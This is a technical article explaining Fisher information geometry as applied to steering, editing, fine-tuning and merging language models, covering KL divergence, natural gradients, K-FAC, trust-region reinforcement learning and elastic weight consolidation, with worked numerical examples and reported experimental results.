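# Fisher information geometry for steering and editing language models

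## Measuring a change by its effect on the output

Fisher information geometry is a branch of statistics that treats probability distributions as points in a space. The distance between two nearby points reflects how easily one could distinguish the two distributions using data. The statistician C. R. Rao proposed the idea in 1945, and Shun-ichi Amari applied it to training neural networks in the 1990s. It applies to language models because they output probability distributions. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. People alter trained models to make them more truthful, correct a fact or suppress a dangerous skill, among other reasons. In each case, they can ask how far the alteration moves those probabilities.

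The Fisher norm measures a change to a model's internals by its effect on the output. The common alternative is to measure the size of the change itself. The change is a list of numbers, or vector, and its length is the Euclidean norm, which is easy to compute and requires no knowledge of the model. But of two changes with the same length, one can overturn the model's prediction while the other barely affects it.

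### Activations, logits and steering vectors

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers this way. The numbers in the residual stream while the model runs are called activations, whereas weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

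After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last hidden state into one score per token, the token's logit. Write λ for the last hidden state and w_y for the row of the unembedding that belongs to token y. The logit of y is then w_y·λ, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(w_y·λ) / Σ_z exp(w_z·λ)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay put.

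A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations as it runs, to change its behavior. The standard method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They took multiple-choice questions that test for a behavior, such as sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and ran the model on each question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once in the letter of the opposite answer. Each time, they recorded the residual stream at the letter's position. The steering vector is the average difference between the two recordings over all the questions. During generation, they multiplied it by a chosen steering strength and added it at every token position after the user's prompt.

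When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea at a steering strength of 2 and warned about sugar, calories and fat at −2. The effect on multiple-choice questions varied by behavior. In Llama 2 13B Chat, strengths of −1, 0 and +1 gave the answer that accepts correction by humans an average probability of 0.45, 0.57 and 0.83. The sycophantic answer had probabilities of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering toward sycophancy made it slightly less likely than no steering. Larger strengths degraded the text, and Panickssery and colleagues chose their range by checking which strengths preserved its quality. Experimenters using this method find the strength by trial, and knowing the effect of a strength of 2 for one vector, layer or model doesn't help much in predicting its effect for another.

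A weight edit changes the model itself, so it applies to every later prompt. For example, an editor might change a single weight matrix so that the model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with a different city. The edited matrix is then also used for prompts unrelated to the Eiffel Tower.

### KL divergence and its second-order form

The usual measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

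KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For tokens drawn from p, it is the average log-likelihood ratio in favor of p over q as the source. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For softmax distributions the divergence has a simple shape. Let A(λ) = log Σ_z exp(w_z·λ), the logarithm of the denominator above, so that log p(y) = w_y·λ − A(λ). Now add a vector d to the last hidden state. Substituting into the definition gives

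KL(p_λ‖p_(λ+d)) = A(λ+d) − A(λ) − d·∇A(λ)

This is the gap at λ+d between the curve A and its tangent at λ. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from this identity in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They argue that two hidden states should count as close when they produce similar output distributions, and that there is no reason to treat Euclidean distance as the right measure of closeness.

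Expanding A around λ cancels the constant and linear terms. What remains, for small d, is

KL ≈ ½ dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A. Differentiating once gives w̄, the average of the unembedding rows when each row carries the probability of its token. Differentiating again gives

H = Σ_y p(y) (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)ᵀ

H is therefore the covariance of the unembedding rows under the model's current prediction. It is the Fisher information matrix of the last hidden state. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive this in full in *FishBack*, with an error term of third order in the step size.

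Adding d changes the logit of token y by w_y·d, and the quadratic form dᵀHd is the variance of these changes when y is drawn from the model's predicted distribution. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this variance is zero for a vector that raises all logits equally. Such a vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the variance is weighted by probability, a large logit change on very unlikely tokens also adds little to it, while a change that separates two leading candidates adds a lot. If the model is nearly certain of the next token, almost any small step has little effect on the output.

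KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Wang and colleagues measure it from the original distribution to the steered one, while Entesari and colleagues measure it in the opposite direction. The two agree to second order, so the same H can be used for both.

The two norms can differ greatly, for example when the activations are the logits themselves. Consider two separate changes, one that adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 and one that adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.01. Each leaves all other logits unchanged. For a token with probability p, the variance of the logit change is p(1 − p), and the exact divergence is log(1 + p(e − 1)) − p.

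| | Token with probability 0.5 | Token with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm of the change | 1 | 1 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.731 | 0.027 |
| Fisher norm of the change | 0.500 | 0.099 |
| Quadratic estimate of KL (nats) | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Exact KL (nats) | 0.120 | 0.007 |

The lengths are equal, but the divergences differ by a factor of 17. The rare token's logit would have to rise by about 2.8 to produce a divergence of 0.120 nats. The quadratic estimate gives a rise of nearly 5, but it holds only for small steps.

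Euclidean length still gives an upper bound on the change in output. Entesari and colleagues prove that, at the last hidden state, the KL divergence and its quadratic estimate are both at most half the squared length of the logit change, which is itself at most a fixed multiple of the squared length of the steering vector. A short enough vector added there therefore changes the output distribution only slightly, whatever its direction. In the example, the bound is 0.5 nats for both tokens, which is four times the actual KL divergence for one and about 70 times for the other.

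### Carrying the measure back to earlier layers

CAA and most other steering methods act on a middle layer, and several more layers transform the vector before it reaches the unembedding. To first order, a small step v in the residual stream at the chosen layer moves the last hidden state by Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to the activation at that layer. Putting Jv in the place of d gives

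KL ≈ ½ (Jv)ᵀH(Jv) = ½ vᵀGv, with G = JᵀHJ

Mathematicians call G a pullback metric, because it carries a measure of distance on the output back to an earlier space. With it the two ways of sizing a step stand side by side:

Euclidean norm of v = √(vᵀv)

Fisher norm of v = √(vᵀGv)

Half the squared Fisher norm of a step approximates the KL divergence it causes, in nats. At the last hidden state, J is the identity, so G equals H. The two norms agree up to a constant factor only when G is a multiple of the identity. In practice G is strongly anisotropic, as Wang and colleagues found at every layer they examined in GPT-2 Small, so the Fisher norm is not redundant.

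The Fisher norm is strictly a seminorm, because some nonzero steps have size zero when no later layer turns them into a change of logits. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, stress that a step of some length in such a direction may still change the output, since G varies from point to point. They also describe how to compute the norm without building a large matrix. The Jacobian of the logits alone can have more than a billion entries for one prompt, but a single pass of automatic differentiation gives the logit change for any one direction v. The Fisher norm is the standard deviation of that change under the model's predicted distribution. Methods that must invert G to find the direction with the smallest Fisher norm among all possible ones require a much harder computation.

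Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility of CAA and related methods to an unstated assumption that activation space is flat, so that steps of equal length have the same effect in every direction. This criticism fits the practice of setting steering strength by length. It applies less well to how CAA finds its direction because, as they note, CAA averages observed differences rather than minimizing a distance.

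For small steps, the approximation works in real networks as the derivation implies. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the predicted ½vᵀGv with the measured KL divergence for small steps at three depths in 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

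Cavanagh and colleagues tested larger changes, made by rewording the prompt instead of steering. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, made 50 single-token rewordings of each, and asked which distance between the input embeddings best ranked the rewordings by how much they changed the next-token distribution. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, Euclidean distance achieved a mean rank correlation of 0.21, while a Fisher distance accumulated along the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings achieved 0.84. They measured the change in the next-token distribution with a symmetric form of KL divergence, which the Fisher metric approximates by construction. The result therefore shows that the approximation remains useful for whole-token changes, but it is not an independent test of behavior. Two other metrics pulled back from the output, based on the ordinary distance and the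 angle between probability vectors, also beat the plain input distances by a wide margin. Much of the gain therefore comes from taking the network's Jacobian into account, and a smaller part from choosing Fisher's metric at the output.

The same construction covers weights. For a model with weights θ, the Fisher information matrix is

F = E_x E_y [ ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

where the gradients are with respect to θ, x ranges over inputs and y over outputs drawn from the model's own prediction for x. A small change d to the weights then causes an average KL divergence of about ½dᵀFd over those inputs, and its Fisher norm is √(dᵀFd). Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, derives this expansion and uses it to explain why updates sized by F behave differently from updates sized by length. The average over inputs is part of the definition of F, whereas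 G as defined above belongs to a single prompt.

### Why coordinates matter

A second argument for the Fisher norm is that the Euclidean length of a step depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations. Suppose a hidden vector h feeds directly into a weight matrix W. If we replace h by Dh, for any invertible matrix D, and W by WD⁻¹, the product is the same, so the network computes the same function. But if D stretches the first coordinate tenfold, a step of length 1 along that coordinate becomes a step of length 10 with the same effect on the output.

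In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made such replacements in small image classifiers. In a network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same and the logits moved by at most about 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors, which depends on Euclidean angles, shifted by 0.13 on average.

The replacement doesn't change the Fisher norm. In the new coordinates, a step v becomes Dv and the metric G becomes D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹. The factors of D cancel in the squared norm, which is still vᵀGv. The norm must stay the same because it measures a change in output probabilities, and the replacement doesn't affect the output.

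This argument has less force in a transformer's residual stream than it first appears to, because layers there normalize the vector before using it. RMSNorm, a common normalization, divides the vector by a quantity proportional to its Euclidean length, which an arbitrary stretch of the coordinates would change. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) therefore admits only rotations and reflections as coordinate changes that an RMSNorm transformer's weights can absorb. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, allows fewer still. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so they leave both norms unchanged. Picozzi claims more broadly that predictive behavior favors no coordinate system for activations. That is right if any network with the same outputs counts as the same model, even one that no longer has a standard transformer's normalization.

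Training also makes the individual axes of the residual stream differ from other directions, although in theory they should be interchangeable. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates one coordinate at a time. For steering, the better reason to prefer the Fisher norm is that it estimates how much a step changes the model's output.

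Practical methods can still lose the invariance. Many of them invert G, which is close to singular, and stabilize the inversion by damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. The identity is tied to one set of coordinates. Picozzi measured the effect at the last hidden state of Pythia-410M, a small open model, by stretching the coordinates and solving for the steering direction again. When the damping matrix was transformed along with the coordinates, the result matched the original direction to within one part in a trillion. With a fresh identity matrix in the new coordinates, the median relative error was 1.23, so the error was typically larger than the direction itself. A damped method therefore still depends on a Euclidean metric chosen by the user.

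### Chentsov's theorem and what it leaves open

Any metric on the output probabilities, including ordinary Euclidean distance, is invariant under changes of activation coordinates once it is pulled back through the network, so invariance alone is not a reason to choose Fisher's metric. The argument for Fisher's metric rests on a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chentsov.

The theorem concerns changes in how we record outcomes that neither add nor remove information. Suppose that each time a model produces the token "the", we flip a fair coin to decide whether to write it in blue or red. The vocabulary now has one more outcome, but the color carries no information about the model, so the distance between two models should stay the same. Up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions over finite sets of outcomes that leaves distances unchanged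 under every such split.

The squared Fisher length of a small change u in the probabilities is Σ u(y)²/p(y), so a token with probability p whose probability changes by u contributes u²/p. If a coin flip splits that token into two, each new token has probability p/2 and change u/2. They contribute (u²/4)/(p/2) each, or u²/p together, so the Fisher length stays the same. The token's contribution to the squared Euclidean length falls from u² to u²/2, so the split would make two models look closer in Euclidean distance.

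Statisticians state the condition in terms of sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data about which distribution in a family produced them. In the example, the token without its color is a sufficient statistic. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) reviews the original theorem, which applied only to finite sets of outcomes, and its later extensions. It then proves a version for a single exponential family. Softmax distributions with a fixed unembedding form such a family. The new version closes a gap left by the earlier results, which required a metric defined on a vast collection of models at once and so did not rule out some other natural metric on one particular family.

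The theorem determines which metric to use once someone has decided to measure statistical distinguishability. It gives no reason to think that the change with the smallest effect on the output is the best one. Picozzi, who argues for the Fisher metric, separates what behavior should change from how to change it with little disturbance elsewhere, and leaves the choice of behavior to human preferences and oversight.

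Even as a measure of disturbance, the Fisher metric is limited because it ignores what tokens mean. This follows from the condition that makes the metric unique. Relabeling the outcomes adds no information, so the metric must give the same value however the tokens are shuffled. Moving one percentage point of probability from "safe" to "harmless" therefore counts as the same size of change as moving it from "safe" to "lethal", if "harmless" and "lethal" start out equally likely. Picozzi encounters this limit in relations such as that between capital cities, where a change shifts probability from one set of tokens to a separate set, and concludes that describing such a shift requires an additional distance between the tokens themselves. The limit also matters for safety. In the worked example, nearly tripling the probability of a token that had a 1 percent chance is a change of only 0.007 nats,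 even if the token is the first word of a reply that the model should refuse to give.

### One prompt or many, one token or a whole reply

G depends on the activation where it is computed, so it differs for every prompt and token position. A Fisher norm from one prompt estimates the effect on that prompt's next token, but that estimate may not hold for other prompts or positions. To preserve behavior more widely, one can average G over a set of reference prompts. For a fixed step v, the averaged matrix gives the average KL divergence over that set, again to second order. This average can hide a large change on one prompt. For example, a mean of 0.01 nats over 100 prompts could come from 1 nat on one prompt and zero on the rest.

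Picozzi compared a metric computed from the steered prompts alone with one averaged over four separate reference prompts. The steering vectors were computed on four prompts per objective and then reused on others. At an equal effect on the target behavior, the averaged metric at least halved the disturbance to continuations of the reference prompts. Because the same four reference prompts were used to compute the metric and to test it, the result shows that the choice of metric matters but is weaker evidence about other prompts.

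For weight edits, F also depends on the choice of inputs x. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which solve directly for a change to a weight matrix, protect existing behavior using a matrix they compute from a layer's activations on sample text. *Moir* (2026) identifies this matrix as one factor of a standard approximation to the Fisher matrix for the distribution the text came from, so the choice of sample text determines the metric.

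H and G as derived above concern a single next token, but users read whole replies. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the steered and original distributions over replies is the sum of the expected per-token divergences, so a steady 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The expectation is over partial replies written by the steered model, which drift away from what the original model would have written, so steering an early token can change the context for every later token.

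Entesari and colleagues replace this drifting average with an average over partial replies from the original model, which they can estimate once and hold fixed. They prove that, for a reply of fixed length, the resulting gradient matches that of the full divergence to first order in the steering vectors. The second-order errors accumulate over positions, and the bounds on them do not guarantee accuracy for large interventions. When CAA adds a vector at every position of a long reply, the Fisher norm for one token can be small while the change to the whole reply is large.

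## Natural gradient updates and how the Fisher matrix is approximated

The Fisher norm measures the size of a given change. The Fisher matrix can also determine which change to make to improve an objective, such as the probability of a correct answer, while moving the output as little as possible. This step is the natural gradient, which Amari introduced in 1998. The exact Fisher matrix is too large to store for any language model of useful size, so practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

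### The best step for a fixed KL budget

Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the weights. A small step d improves the objective by about g·d and causes a KL divergence of about ½dᵀFd. With a KL budget of ε nats, the problem is to

maximize g·d subject to ½dᵀFd ≤ ε

At the best step, the gradient of the gain is a multiple of the gradient of the cost, so g = μFd for some positive number μ. The step therefore points along F⁻¹g, and substituting this into the constraint gives its length:

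d = √(2ε / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

The gain is √(2ε gᵀF⁻¹g), so doubling it takes four times the budget. If we replace F with the identity matrix, the budget limits Euclidean length and the same argument yields the ordinary gradient. Plain gradient descent is thus the best strategy for someone who measures steps by length. (Training minimizes a loss, so optimizers take the step with the opposite sign.)

One can also fix the improvement in the objective at b and minimize the KL divergence. The resulting step is bF⁻¹g / (gᵀF⁻¹g), and its KL divergence is approximately b² / (2gᵀF⁻¹g) nats. Activation steering often uses this version, with G in place of F.

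Suppose a model has two parameters and answers two yes-or-no questions. Each parameter is the log-odds of "yes" on one question, and the model currently gives "yes" a probability p of 0.5 on the first question and 0.01 on the second. The Fisher information of a log-odds parameter is p(1 − p). F is the average over the two questions, so it has 0.125 and 0.00495 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The objective is the sum of the two log-odds, so g = (1, 1), and the budget is an average of 0.001 nats per question.

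| | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Step | (0.124, 0.124) | (0.025, 0.623) |
| Euclidean norm | 0.175 | 0.624 |
| Quadratic estimate of KL (nats) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Exact KL (nats) | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| Gain in the objective | 0.248 | 0.648 |

For the same estimated KL divergence, the natural step is 3.6 times as long and gains 2.6 times as much. Nearly all of the step goes into the second question, where the log-odds can move a long way before the output distribution changes much. The probability of "Yes" on that question rises from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. The exact divergence exceeds the budget by more than a fifth, so a careful implementation computes it after the step and shortens the step if necessary.

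### Substitutes for the full matrix

The Fisher matrix of a model with one billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up about four million terabytes at ordinary precision. The crudest substitute keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight:

F_i = E[ (∂log p(y|x) / ∂θ_i)² ]

Inverting the matrix then only requires taking the reciprocal of each diagonal entry, but the diagonal leaves out every interaction between weights. Suppose two weights have almost the same effect on the output, so that F has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Raising both by t gives a squared Fisher norm of 3.8t², while raising one and lowering the other by t gives 0.2t² because their effects nearly cancel. The diagonal Fisher gives 2t² in both cases, which is about half the correct value in the first and ten times the correct value in the second. A diagonal Fisher is therefore better suited to ranking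 single weights than to predicting the KL divergence from changing many at once.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015, retains some of the interactions. Consider one layer with weight matrix W, input a and output Wa. For a single prediction, the gradient of log p with respect to W is δaᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The layer's exact Fisher matrix is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. K-FAC replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages:

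F_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[δδᵀ]

K-FAC approximates a layer's Fisher matrix as the Kronecker product of A, the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, and S, the second-moment matrix of its output gradients. The approximation is exact if the inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients. In its simplest form, K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. Inverting the approximate matrix takes little computation because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. The natural gradient for the layer is then S⁻¹(∇W)A⁻¹. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the exact matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million. Some methods for editing facts use the same factors.

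The product of averages can still misstate how sensitive the output is along a particular direction. In 2018, Thomas George and colleagues proposed an eigenvalue-corrected form of K-FAC. It keeps the eigenvectors of A and S, which together define a set of directions for the layer's weights. It replaces the eigenvalues with the average squared gradient along each direction, which estimates the sensitivity directly. This is still an approximation because it treats the directions as independent.

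Another approach avoids storing the matrix. For one prediction, the Fisher matrix of the weights is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights and p is the vector of token probabilities. To multiply this matrix by a vector v, a program computes Jv with one pass of automatic differentiation, multiplies the result by diag(p) − ppᵀ, and applies Jᵀ with a backward pass. For many examples, it sums the results. The conjugate gradient method then solves Fx = g using only these Fisher-vector products, one per iteration. It starts from a guess and improves it along a new direction at each iteration.

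### Damping

The number of iterations depends on the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and Fisher matrices have many eigenvalues close to zero. Damping reduces this ratio by solving (F + αI)x = g instead of Fx = g. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this multiplies the gradient by 1/(λ + α) instead of 1/λ. The step is therefore close to the natural gradient where λ is much larger than α, and close to the plain gradient scaled by 1/α where λ is much smaller.

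Damping also limits step length. Without it, the update takes a huge step in any direction that seems to have almost no effect on the output, and the quadratic estimate no longer holds for a step that large. In the two-question example, damping equal to 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue leaves the gain almost unchanged at 0.647, while damping equal to the largest eigenvalue cuts it to 0.345, not far above the plain gradient's gain.

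Picozzi, who solves the corresponding problem for activations, typically sets α to 1 percent of the largest eigenvalue of G. The ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue is then at most 101, whatever the width of the model, and a standard bound guarantees a relative error of one in a million within 85 iterations. The bound assumes exact arithmetic, but language models commonly use bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In tests on two Pythia models, rounding error from solving in bfloat16 changed the direction substantially, and at worst almost completely. The cosine similarity to the 32-bit solution was between 0.06 and 0.54 in absolute value.

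### The true and the empirical Fisher

Many programs compute the Fisher matrix from the labels in the training data, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, despite its name, it is not a sample estimate of the true Fisher, because the definition requires outputs drawn from the model's own predictions.

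Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. The true Fisher information of the log-odds is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If the label is "yes", the squared gradient is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller than the true Fisher information. If the label is "no", the squared gradient is 0.99², or about 0.98. When 99 percent of the labels are "yes", the average squared gradient is also 0.0099. The empirical Fisher matrix, which averages squared gradients over the observed labels, therefore agrees with the true Fisher matrix when the labels follow the model's probabilities and there are enough of them.

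Kunstner and colleagues argue that large neural networks rarely meet this condition because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. The gradients at the training labels then shrink toward zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, even though the output is still sensitive to the weights. When the model fits poorly, the gradients are large, and dividing by their squares makes the steps shrink as the gradients grow. In small regression and classification problems, the empirical Fisher sometimes worked well as a substitute for the true Fisher, but on a housing-price dataset it gave update directions nearly opposite to the natural gradient.

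According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, the empirical Fisher matrix keeps the natural gradient's approximate independence of how the model is parameterized. But it loses the link to KL divergence, so half of a squared norm computed from it does not estimate KL divergence in nats. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per example from the model's predicted distribution gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

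Where only the relative importance of weights matters, even rougher substitutes can work. The Adam optimizer stores a running average of squared gradients for every weight, and *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this average can replace a separately computed Fisher diagonal. The two differ because Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, uses training labels rather than labels sampled from the model, and includes gradients from earlier versions of the weights. If the labels were sampled from the model, the individual gradients would have a mean of zero, so averaging before squaring would change the expected result only by a scale factor. This isn't guaranteed with training labels.

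| Use (scores in percent) | Diagonal Fisher | Adam's stored values | No Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight fine-tuned language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Removing 75% of an image classifier's weights | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep in BERT | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Learning ten image tasks in sequence | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 |

Computing the Fisher for the merging experiment took about eight hours, whereas loading Adam's values took less than a second. The diagonal Fisher in these comparisons is the empirical version, so the results show that one rough measure of importance can replace another, but not that either is close to the true Fisher. The merging result also depended on which checkpoints were used. With each model's most accurate checkpoint instead of its last one, the diagonal Fisher scored 59.0 and Adam's values scored 55.1.

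The overall scale of the values mattered only in the sequential learning experiment. When Li and colleagues used Adam's values there without rescaling them, accuracy fell to 61.5 percent, about the same as with no Fisher. Adam's values can therefore be used to rank weights, but not on their own to set a KL budget.

### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts probability toward the tokens that led to higher rewards. The answers come from the model before the update, so they become a poor guide if the update changes the model too much. A trust region limits the change per update. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the average KL divergence between the old and new models. It finds the natural gradient direction with conjugate gradients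 and Fisher-vector products, scales the step to the limit, and shortens it if the measured divergence is too large.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler method from 2017, replaced the KL limit with clipping. It compares each sampled token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio further once it leaves a fixed range. This ratio is a poor proxy for KL divergence. With a limit of 20 percent, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which produces a KL divergence of about 0.020 nats if the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. A rise from 0.01 to 0.012 is also within the limit but produces only about 0.0002 nats, a hundred times less.

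Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) restored an explicit KL limit for language models in *TROLL*. After each forward pass, their method compares the new distribution over the next token with the old one. If the divergence is within the limit, the method keeps the new distribution. Otherwise, it uses the closest distribution that satisfies the limit, which it computes by taking a weighted average of the old and new log-probabilities and normalizing so that the probabilities sum to one. A one-dimensional search finds the weight. The update then uses the adjusted probabilities, and an added penalty pulls the model's actual output toward them. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, but in most experiments 5 to 10 of them held 99.999 percent of the probability on average, so the method only has to store a few tokens per position.

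On held-out problems from the mathematics dataset used for training, Qwen3-8B scored 71.5 percent after PPO with TROLL and 60.2 percent after PPO with clipping. With GRPO, a popular variant that estimates the value of an answer by comparing several answers to the same question, it scored 69.1 percent with TROLL and 64.0 with clipping. With another variant, GSPO, training with clipping collapsed and the score fell to zero, while TROLL reached 70.6 percent. TROLL helped less on seven other mathematics test sets, where it scored 55.1 percent against 54.1 for clipping with GRPO, and did slightly worse than clipping with one other variant. In code generation, TROLL improved success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

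The KL limit doesn't directly optimize these task scores, so they are independent evidence that limiting KL makes training more stable. Becker and colleagues also found that TROLL adjusted about as many tokens as clipping did, which suggests that the gain did not come from restricting more of them. But TROLL measures each update from the model just before it, so many small updates can still add up to a large change from the original model's behavior. TROLL computes the KL divergence from the output probabilities, so it doesn't need the Fisher matrix. The matrix is useful for finding a good direction before taking a step, but it isn't needed to check the step's size afterwards.

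### Penalties that hold important weights in place

A model trained on a new task often loses its ability to do an old one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ* holds the weights after the old task, F_i is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix on the old task's data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum without λ is half the squared Fisher norm of the change in weights, so the penalty approximates λ times the KL divergence on the old data, to the extent that the diagonal approximation is accurate. The sequential learning results in the table above come from this method.

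EWC's benefit depends on the kind of forgetting. In Li and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from 95.9 to 99.6 percent when the model was given the pair of digits to choose between. When the model had to choose among all the digits seen so far, accuracy was 19.2 percent with EWC and 19.9 percent without it.

Safety researchers have adopted EWC because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety alignment as the old task and adapts EWC, among other methods, to fine-tuning on benign and poisoned data. *Act on What You See* (2026) applies EWC to a robot navigation model that learned socially acceptable movement and then learned to slow down before collisions. It estimates parameter importance from frames in which the robot was safe, and the penalty protects the earlier behavior.

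*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses more than the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, formed as the product of two thin matrices. In each layer, the method splits the correction into what it calls an alignment-critical component, which lies along the leading eigenvectors of that layer's Fisher matrix, and a task-specific remainder. It then penalizes the alignment-critical component. Across 30 layers, this component was concentrated in the middle and deep layers. The leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the output is most sensitive, but that doesn't show that they carry safety behavior in particular, since changes that disrupt grammar or formatting could also have a large Fisher norm.

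A penalty can be called "Fisher" without measuring sensitivity. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies guard models, which screen other models' inputs and outputs. It penalizes changes to their activations along safety-related directions, and its "Fisher" weight for each direction is the average squared activation along it. The formula contains no derivative of the output, so a direction with large activations gets a large weight even if it has no effect on later layers.

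The true Fisher also has a drawback for protecting refusals. For a choice between refusing and complying, the Fisher information of the log-odds is 0.25 when the model is undecided, 0.0099 when it refuses 99 percent of the time and 0.0001 when it refuses 99.99 percent of the time. EWC therefore gives the least weight to the prompts that the model refuses most reliably. This is correct for small changes, which barely affect such refusals, but fine-tuning can move the weights far enough to overturn them. Raising λ strengthens the penalty everywhere without changing this imbalance. An alternative is to run the model on a set of safety prompts during fine-tuning and penalize the measured KL divergence from the original model. This takes more computation but doesn't depend on a quadratic estimate made before training.

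### Natural-gradient fine-tuning and a stronger baseline

Picozzi compared natural-gradient LoRA with a baseline that used such a measured-KL penalty. The natural-gradient method computes updates to both of LoRA's thin matrices from the full Fisher matrix, using Fisher-vector products instead of a diagonal or K-FAC approximation. Picozzi compared how much the two methods changed the output on held-out prompts unrelated to the training examples, at equal gain on the training objective.

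In Pythia-410M, Adam caused 60 to 250 times as much off-target change as natural-gradient LoRA. Another experiment, in Pythia-70M, compared the natural gradient with tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a KL penalty added to its loss. Both methods reached every target, but AdamW caused 1.57 times as much off-target KL as the natural gradient (95 percent interval 1.14 to 1.98) across three target gains, eight random seeds and 16 held-out prompts.

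Without a penalty, Adam's objective does nothing to keep other outputs fixed, so a comparison with it measures the combined benefit of trying to preserve those outputs and using the Fisher matrix to do so. The AdamW baseline also aims to preserve them, so the main remaining difference is the better choice of steps. The much smaller ratio in that comparison suggests that most of the advantage over Adam came from the preservation goal, and that an ordinary optimizer can achieve much of it by penalizing KL directly. The two experiments used different models and LoRA sizes, so they don't show exactly how much of the larger ratio the penalty would have removed.

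The remaining advantage is statistically clear, but it is in KL divergence, which the Fisher matrix approximates. Picozzi also measured whether the gains transferred to the wider task and whether the model kept its general capabilities. He reports that those results support no broader conclusion. The experiment did not test whether the model kept its safety behavior.

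## Merging models with Fisher weights

Elastic weight consolidation uses a quadratic penalty to keep a model close to its earlier weights while it learns a new task. Model merging applies the same penalty to several finished models at once. Someone might want to combine a mathematics model and a coding model, both fine-tuned from the same base, into a single set of weights that handles both tasks without further training. Running the merged model takes no more compute than running one of its sources, whereas averaging the predictions of five models requires running all five.

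The simplest merge takes the plain average of each weight across the models, which treats every weight as equally important to every model. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (Matena and Raffel, 2021) instead uses the Fisher information to set how much each model's value counts in the average.

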